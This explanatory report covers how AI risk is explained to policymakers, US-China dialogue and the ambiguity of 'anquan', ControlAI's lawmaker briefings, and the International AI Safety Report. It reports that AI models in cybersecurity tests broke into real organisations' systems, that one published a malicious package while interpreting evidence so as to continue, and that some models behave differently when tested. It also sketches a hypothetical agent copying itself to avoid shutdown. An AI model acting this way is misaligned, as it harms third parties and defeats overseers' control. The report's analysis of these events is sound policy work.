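# Explaining AI risk to policymakers and engaging China's governing institutions on it

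## What has to be explained, to whom, and where it can go wrong

Explaining AI risk to policymakers means turning technical findings about artificial intelligence into statements that ministers, legislators, regulators and diplomats can act on. The people who do this brief members of parliament, write reports for governments, help draft laws and technical standards, and take part in talks between states. Much of this work concerns China. American and Chinese companies build the world's most advanced AI systems, and an accident with one of them could affect other countries, as Matt Sheehan argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

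The systems in question are general-purpose models, which means a single one can write an essay, program a computer and answer questions in chemistry. The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier AI. In mid-2026 they included Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. For example, a gang might have a model search a hospital's software for a flaw and write code to exploit it. The model would be doing just what its users want. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers could copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after the company tries to shut it down.

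Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, use the term more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that has the necessary capabilities, tends to use them against its overseers, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause it, partly because AI agents lost their way on long tasks, but their evidence stops before December 2025. In the security tests that Anthropic examined in 2026, models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in a single run, which weakens that reason for their judgment.

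### From a finding to a policy

There are roughly six steps between a laboratory and a statute. Someone observes something (the finding), infers a danger from it (the claim about risk) and says how sure they are (the degree of certainty). Usually someone else then works out what this means for a particular official (the consequence for the listener) and asks that official for something (the request). Lawyers or diplomats then write it into a law, a standard or an agreement (the instrument). Information gets lost at every handover, and an episode from 2026 shows how.

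In July of that year Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and fetch a hidden piece of information. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs models broke into the real systems of three organisations. An accurate summary also has to say that Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something, had left off the safeguards it includes in its products, and had not said which systems were off limits. A briefing note headed "AI escapes from lab and hacks companies" omits all of this, and "escapes" is wrong because the models already had an open internet connection.

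It was harder to work out what the finding meant for risk. In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup. By September its researchers had replayed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned, saying that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It added that they never pursued anything beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

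If the equipment was at fault, officials need to regulate the testing firm, but if the model was at fault, they need to decide what its developer should have to show before release. An official who works on cybercrime may wrongly classify the episode as misuse, although no person intended the harm. The equipment explanation also had an early advantage in the press. Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic later said it had stated this claim too strongly, since it rested only on what the model had written about itself. Anyone who briefed a minister from press reports in August would have passed the claim on as fact.

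Such accidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic's researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulated task that a model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These higher rates estimate what a model does once it is in that situation, rather than how often accidents happen across all runs, and Anthropic cautioned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Both sets of figures are correct, so an advocate who wants to alarm a legislator will cite 80%, while a lobbyist who wants to reassure one will cite one in 23,500.

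Climate science has a partial remedy for this. When authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to fixed scales of likelihood, so that a word like "likely" has the same meaning throughout. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found that many people were producing evidence on AI and a few were gathering and sorting it, but there was no established process for settling what the field agrees on. He was writing before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI. Even with better wording, officials would still face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench a useless rule and waiting for proof may let the harm happen first.

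A finding about a model has to be explained in terms of what it means for a particular audience. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. If one of them had been a Chinese power company whose engineers noticed the attack and traced it to an American AI developer, diplomats would have had to consider whether it was an act of aggression. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. That danger is most of what matters to a foreign ministry, and a technical briefing that spends its hour on the model's reasoning may never get to it.

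The finding also doesn't settle what to request. It would support a modest request, such as making testing firms prove that their machines are offline before a test begins. Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science in support of a far larger request, a coordinated and verifiable limit on the pace of frontier development. Technical people and diplomats tend to disagree about which requests are worth making. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, asked seven former officials and six people from the AI safety side to rate twelve topics for US–China talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The safety group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is small and drawn mostly from one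 person's contacts, so it proves little about either profession, but only the former officials had experience of official talks.

An agreement can fail because of a single term. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of giving its companies an advantage. The agreement did not last, and Kimmel points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A rule about what an AI model intended or believed would be even harder to apply, since the model's own developer revised its account of this within weeks. A ban on acting "outside the authorised task" has a different problem, because in the Anthropic tests nobody had written down what was authorised.

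### Who does the explaining, and through which channels

Scientists supply the findings and often the public authority. Policy staff in think tanks, advocacy groups and legislators' offices turn the findings into memos and draft clauses. Former diplomats such as Kimmel know which requests a foreign ministry can consider. China has a similar mix of people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers single out Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

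Government testers are the newest group. They work in AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023, and the United States followed. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the American institute was planning a worldwide network of them. The testers also produce their own findings. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this incident separately from the company's own because the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

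Few people know both the technical and the diplomatic side of this work well. AI researchers earn their reputations with new results. Bommasani observes that they give less credit for surveys of existing evidence, which policymakers most need, and that most of them have never worked on scientific consensus. Diplomats are generalists, and judging what a test result means takes regular contact with the leading laboratories. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the only US government body that really has such contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute. Moving from the technical side into government can also be risky. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job because of his time at the company.

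The Asia Society analysis calls the institutional version of this problem the expertise-authority gap. The bodies that can evaluate AI models are separate from the bodies that can make decisions about them. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can make recommendations but cannot hold back a release, and the US order of June 2026 on testing kept participation voluntary. China also has no single body that both specialises in frontier risk and has authority over it. In the Anthropic episode, hardly anyone who could have changed a country's law was able to tell a configuration mistake from misalignment.

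Talks between countries also separate technical knowledge from the authority to make commitments. In Track I talks, officials can commit their governments. In Track II talks, experts and former officials meet unofficially, so they can speculate and admit ignorance but can't make binding commitments. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outsiders. Most of the technical knowledge is in Track II, and Kimmel cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Sheehan would use the official channel for sensitive matters, such as emerging threats, and the unofficial channel for less sensitive ones.

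He also thinks the exchanges are worth having even without trust. An American delegate cannot check a Chinese official's assurance that China takes some risk seriously and tests for it, but during a detailed conversation it usually becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. This is useful to know even though it doesn't guarantee action, and only a delegation that includes someone with technical knowledge can find it out.

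### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a proposal addressed to Chinese engineers, borrows a definition of each. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian even though all its parts work has a safety problem, while one whose software an attacker has tampered with has a security problem. Zhao says that Chinese engineers know the difference, but that reviewers are prone to check for accidents and forget about attackers when a review document uses one word for both. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese laws and national standards use *anquan* for both.

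Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security". The official English title of one Chinese draft standard for generative AI uses "security requirements", but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote "safety" in most of the document because they judged that it deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. For a draft Chinese AI law, they decided case by case. These decisions are reasonable, but an official who reads only the English cannot see that the translators made a choice.

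Political usage broadens the word's meaning further. For years Chinese leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, inferred from the context that this meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, whereas a Western safety researcher would take "controllable" to mean that people can switch a model off. Kimmel sees the same ambiguity in Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI, which could refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners. Two delegations could agree to that phrase in good faith but have different understandings of what it obliges them to do.

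Analysts disagree over how far this goes. In December 2024 the main Chinese AI developers signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that Chinese regulators soon afterwards issued safety standards whose list of 31 risks began with political offences, such as undermining national unity, and that 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to those standards. This is good evidence that *anquan* includes political censorship, but weaker evidence that it excludes catastrophic risk. Context can sometimes settle the point. When the Communist Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, Sheehan found that the phrase appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, with online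 content in a separate section.

The English terms are also changing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime, and the American institute has dropped "safety" from its name too. Even a perfect translation would leave large differences between the institutions that use these words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares official texts from 2023 to 2025, finds that the European Union applies the shared vocabulary to a product to certify, the United States to a system to optimise, and China to social infrastructure to govern.

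Some losses in translation are deliberate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines Chinese versions and summaries of four Western essays on AI risk. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese versions and summaries mentioned it, and one translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Someone in Beijing who read only versions like these would learn much of the technical argument but little about the politics that came with it.

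The Anthropic incidents were a safety matter for the laboratory, because its models harmed their surroundings, and a security matter for the three organisations that were broken into. If two governments promised to warn each other of "AI *anquan* incidents", one might leave out such a case as a testing mishap, while the other might report a chatbot that had produced banned political content. Negotiators can avoid this mismatch by describing the event in the text, for instance as an AI system entering a computer network without the owner's permission, and letting each side choose its own term for it.

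## Briefing lawmakers one at a time: the ControlAI campaign

ControlAI is a British non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Since late 2024 its staff, who numbered fewer than 15 in early 2026, have asked to meet as many legislators as they can reach. At each meeting they explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask the legislator to support the campaign publicly. They began in the United Kingdom and went on to Canada, Germany and the United States.

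In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, the adviser who leads the British work, describes her briefings from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually meaning they had tried ChatGPT for a small task such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". The percentage is her impression, since she tested nobody. Parliament as a whole may be less familiar with AI than the people she briefed, because at first she sought out those with a known interest in it.

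The main obstacle was lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a week reading about AI.

### What happens in a briefing

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez wrote to parliamentarians, wrote again when they did not answer, and asked those she met to introduce her to a colleague. More parliamentarians agreed to a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. Several said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and they were glad to hear about the risks.

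She starts with a list of eminent people who have warned about extinction before explaining why they might be worried. She avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking". A lawmaker who signs something must be able to defend it to a constituent or a journalist, so she also uses phrases that are easy to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI model picks up its abilities from large amounts of data, and even its developers cannot easily tell how it works inside. The phrase is a fair summary, but it leaves out the many decisions that developers do make and that a law could regulate, such as what data to use and which tests a model must pass before release.

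She argues for regulation by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can hold several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and drug companies have to complete several phases of trials, so she thinks AI developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. The comparison is weakest on the central question of how to demonstrate it. Engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but there is no agreed test that would prove an advanced AI model safe. A campaigner can argue that this is a reason to stop building such models, and a company can argue that it makes the rule unworkable.

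Some objections rest on assumptions that lawmakers state only when she asks. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for". Others thought the effort was hopeless because governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

The briefing leads to a single request, that the lawmaker sign a short statement. García Martínez gives the text in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the campaign up to February 2026. The statement opens with the experts' warning about extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It then calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Signing does not give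 a lawmaker much to do afterwards. One interrupted García Martínez to say "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do", and she has since brought up practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

### Borrowed authority

The list of names comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Those who signed it agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

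García Martínez says she needs the list because, when she simply tells people that AI could cause extinction, they ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. When she hands over the list, the listener reads it, sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it, and wants to know what is worrying these people. On loss of control, she cites other authorities, including the International AI Safety Report and a 2025 speech by the British technology secretary.

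The 2023 sentence is short enough for people who disagree about a great deal to sign. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it proposes no policy. ControlAI's statement begins with that sentence and then adds claims about national security and British regulation, so a hurried lawmaker could easily think that Hinton and Altman had endorsed the whole text. ControlAI goes further on its website, where the headline of *Superintelligent AI* is that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories put the two dangers on the same list of priorities, which does not amount to saying that they are equally large.

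Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. Journalists make the same charge. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* blamed Altman's "fear-based marketing" for the calls to regulate, and complained that companies had advertised cybersecurity models as too dangerous for the public. García Martínez replies that Hinton and Bengio have no such company to promote, that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to issue the same warnings. This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it does not show that the warning is right, because sincere experts can be mistaken, and knowing how to build AI models is different from knowing how to forecast a catastrophe.

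Another reply is that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued this in an open letter in autumn 2026. A company that might lose control of its product needs supervision, and there is also a case for supervising one that frightens the public for profit. But this argument doesn't help a lawmaker decide how strict the supervision should be.

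By then the company heads had gone beyond the 2023 sentence. Amodei called for AI companies to advance capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) observed that critics could no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outsiders. This was useful to ControlAI but also awkward, because a lawmaker who defers to the names on the list can now quote some of them in favour of a milder remedy than ControlAI's. Miotti replied for the organisation in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

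Lawmakers who adopt ControlAI's message also tend to adopt its method of citing authorities. In February 2026, the Labour peer Hunt argued for an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, citing Amodei, Hassabis, the head of the security service MI5, Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report.

### Counting the signatures

Of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025, about one in three signed. In March 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), put the British rate at about one in two and reported that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works. According to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, the British statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings.

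The evaluation gives a conversion rate of 48.5%. This rate counts only lawmakers who did not yet support the campaign when they met its staff, and leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting began. The 125 signatures include those people, so dividing 125 by the 160 meetings wrongly suggests that the rate rose from 33% to 50% and then to 78%. If every meeting had been a first briefing of one lawmaker who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, and some 47 would have come by other routes.

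The rise from a third to a half is probably real, but it is poor evidence that the explanation improved. Someone who took six months to decide counts as a refusal in the early figure and as a success in the later one. García Martínez also reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50, he reports, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues and signing felt less risky. Unlike a peer briefed in 2024, one briefed in 2026 could see dozens of familiar names on the statement. Both rates cover only people who accepted a meeting, and ControlAI has not said how many ignored its emails.

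The figure of 279 is the number of people briefed and doesn't show how many agreed. Results outside Britain are even harder to compare. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk where ControlAI's staff and like-minded researchers testified. By August 2026 ControlAI had more than 30 Canadian supporters, but its campaign there sought a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than the British statement. In Germany, one employee has done the briefing, and ControlAI gives no number of supporters. In the United States, slightly more than one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months. Most of those meetings were with staff, who can pass on a message but can't commit the member they work for.

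lgonza and the co-author also set the British campaign beside eight others. Theirs is not a fully independent evaluation. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose this themselves, and they recommend giving the organisation more money. The table uses their data for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns. The column for MPs alone and most of the staff rates are calculations from those data.

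| Campaign | Signatories | Signatories per year | MPs per year | Signatories per year for each employee working on Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 35 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership (2011) | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law (from 2020) | 246 in about 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 | 22–45 |
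| The Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

By the evaluation's measure, ControlAI recruits twice as fast as Zero Hour, the most similar campaign. But over a quarter of ControlAI's signatories sit in devolved legislatures, and about half of the rest are peers. Among MPs alone, the two campaigns have recruited at the same speed, and the People's Pledge recruited more than twice as fast. The claim that ControlAI got more from each employee than Zero Hour is also uncertain, because it depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament.

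Still, ControlAI started with less political support than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. When ControlAI began, the evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Matching an established climate campaign on a subject that few MPs had heard of is a good result. The Big Ask, however, asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, a much smaller commitment, and it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

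### From a signature to a law

García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. Signing does not commit a lawmaker to a vote, and signatories may want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, has led the campaign in the Lords. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success to her would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". The investment is not part of ControlAI's statement.

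Some signatories have nonetheless done more than sign. Members raised superintelligence in two Lords debates in January 2026. In the debate on 29 January, one speaker claimed to be "no Luddite" and praised Britain's AI investment before turning to the danger, much as ControlAI's statement praises specialised AI first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. ControlAI gave input on the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch".

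On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to do serious damage to the country's security because it can displace, get round or disable the human authorities responsible. Where the scientists warned of extinction, the bill refers to national security, a category ministers already use. The definition depends on a system's capabilities, which a developer may not know until the system exists. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to superintelligence, which the government would have to monitor and restrict. Much would depend on how officials defined these precursors. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that offenders could face large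 fines or prison, and that the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because the government controls most of the parliamentary time and usually doesn't support them. The campaign has also kept the subject under discussion in other ways. For instance, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding rules in a Commons debate on 26 October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

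ControlAI has done best with people who cannot pass laws on their own. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI. By September 2026 the government had still not introduced the AI bill that Labour had promised, so even the modest request in the original statement remained unmet.

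It is also unclear how much of the parliamentary activity ControlAI caused. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a different campaign group, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins described earlier. Some lawmakers would have taken an interest after these disclosures without any briefing.

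### Two experiences in Washington

American advocates had tried direct briefings before ControlAI was active in Parliament. In May and June 2023 an adviser who writes as Akash, then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published dialogue between Akash and hath, describes those meetings. Akash had expected mockery, but the staff were curious and grateful. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Some already worried about a rogue AI of the kind seen in films.

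Very few offices intended to do anything about the problem. They were usually glad that someone else was working on it. About one in ten was considering introducing legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's. Akash left with roughly four strong allies, three Democrats and a Republican, and thought finding them was probably most of the value of the trip. Many staff asked to see a draft bill, which Akash did not have.

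Akash had also mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. Congress had few settled opinions about AI at the time, and Akash warned that this openness might not last.

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group founded in June 2023, had a draft bill, which Akash had lacked. Its director, Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that it had held 406 congressional meetings with about six staff on average. He wrote that whenever the group raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". The group asked instead for compulsory private audits of the most advanced models. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release, a power that the American testing institute CAISI lacks. The group also supported about a dozen smaller bills, including one to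 spend $5 million on checking the customers of laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

This approach got the group invited back to meet more senior staff. Three offices accepted its edits to their own bills, including changes to strengthen a safety office or protect officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributes to an exceptionally unproductive Congress. Compulsory audits were about the most members would consider. Congress's two reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. When Green-Lowe published his account, the group was 30 days from closing for lack of money.

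### Blunt and moderate messages

Advocates draw opposite lessons from these experiences. ControlAI's staff believe in stating the worst danger plainly. The MPs and staffers who first saw their statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. García Martínez adds that an advocate who softens the message for one audience will lose that audience's trust once the inconsistency shows. Green-Lowe agrees that a worldwide halt would probably protect people better than audits, if anyone could enact and enforce it. But he sees no way to help bring one about, and would rather make some progress towards a marginally helpful law than none towards the best one.

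Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do, because being blunt about the danger is different from being blunt about the remedy. The British statement is blunt about the danger, but it asks for regulation that the governing party had already promised. Green-Lowe's group was also open about its concern with catastrophic risk, but its staff got blank stares when they proposed a drastic remedy. Lawmakers may well accept that the danger is serious and still reject a drastic remedy. The two requests also differ in what they demand of lawmakers, since a British backbencher who signs a statement risks some embarrassment, whereas a congressional office that sponsors a bill has to put time and political capital into it.

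ControlAI has since tested whether lawmakers will support the drastic remedy too. By February 2026 García Martínez was steering conversations towards a ban, and the letter with more than 70 signatories shows that a sizeable group of British lawmakers will ask for one. In Washington, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and asks for a global ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, so at least some members of Congress now engage with the issue. It is hard to say how much the briefings contributed, because that summer's break-ins may also have prompted the bill. Out-Law thought the bill unlikely to get far because it contradicts the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority.

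Both camps can cite the British government's response in their favour. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Moderates can point out that the government was considering only a narrow measure, and ControlAI can answer that ministers might not have considered even that without pressure for a ban. Sobel has pursued both approaches. In the same month he introduced the ban, the parliamentary human rights committee he chairs called for a broader AI law, with one regulator and stricter duties for riskier systems, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

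## A scientific report written for governments: the International AI Safety Report

ControlAI's staff cite the International AI Safety Report, among other authorities, when they talk to lawmakers about loss of control. Governments commissioned it in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, to get a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, chairs the project. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the 220-page second edition in February 2026. Bengio's team sets out its findings and how certain they are but, unlike campaigners, makes no policy recommendations.

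### Who writes it and who comments on it

A team of more than 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, drafted the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to act on.

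Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries, including China, with a nominee on the panel, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers, and a member of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI belonged to the writing group. The company reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from China's large AI developers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance or Huawei.

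Governments have less power over this report than over the climate assessments it is often compared to. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. This makes the text quicker to finish and harder for a government to weaken, but it also means that a government with a nominee on the panel has not agreed to the report's contents. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that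 the countries themselves backed it.

Bommasani, who was part of the writing group, considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He notes that its sources do not have to be peer-reviewed. The writers choose them for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Much of the important evidence on AI first appears in company documents, so requiring peer review would exclude a great deal of it, but without that requirement readers depend more on the writers' judgement.

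### What changed in the second edition

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to focus on what they call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where the science is least settled, and that a new UN panel would cover the wider issues. They did not apply this limit strictly, since the report still covers jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. The narrower scope suits officials who work on security better than those who work on discrimination.

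The report also adds four OECD scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems still make things up and need people to check their work. If it slows, they become useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they can do many professional tasks that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. Each scenario has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft, for instance, got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stopped getting faster. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely. This gives a finance ministry good reason to plan for more than one scenario, but it doesn't help the ministry decide how much to spend on each.

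Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute are easier to check than the OECD scenarios, which have no probabilities attached. Experts in one of the institute's studies thought there was a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The writer Benjamin Todd, reviewing AI forecasts in October 2026, wrote that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. That was seven months after the International AI Safety Report came out, and already above the score these experts expected for 2030.

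### One risk, from the chapter to the press release

Few ministers will read the report's 220 pages, but many will read the three-page executive summary, and more will hear about the report from a press release or an adviser. The treatment of loss of control shows how much these versions differ.

| Version | How bad it could be | How likely it is | What existing systems can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
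| Chapter (eight pages) | Some experts find human extinction plausible | Experts disagree widely, and some call such scenarios implausible | Early signs of the relevant abilities, too weak to cause loss of control |
| Executive summary (three sentences) | "No clear path to regaining control" | Not mentioned | They lack the capabilities but are improving |
| Highlights in the press release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Some models behave differently when they can tell they are in a test |

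The report's summary is calmer about loss of control than the chapter behind it. It states that existing systems cannot cause a loss of control, but omits that experts disagree about future ones and that some of them fear extinction. It also leaves out the chapter's warning that managing the risk could require "substantial advance preparation", which is the part an official could act on.

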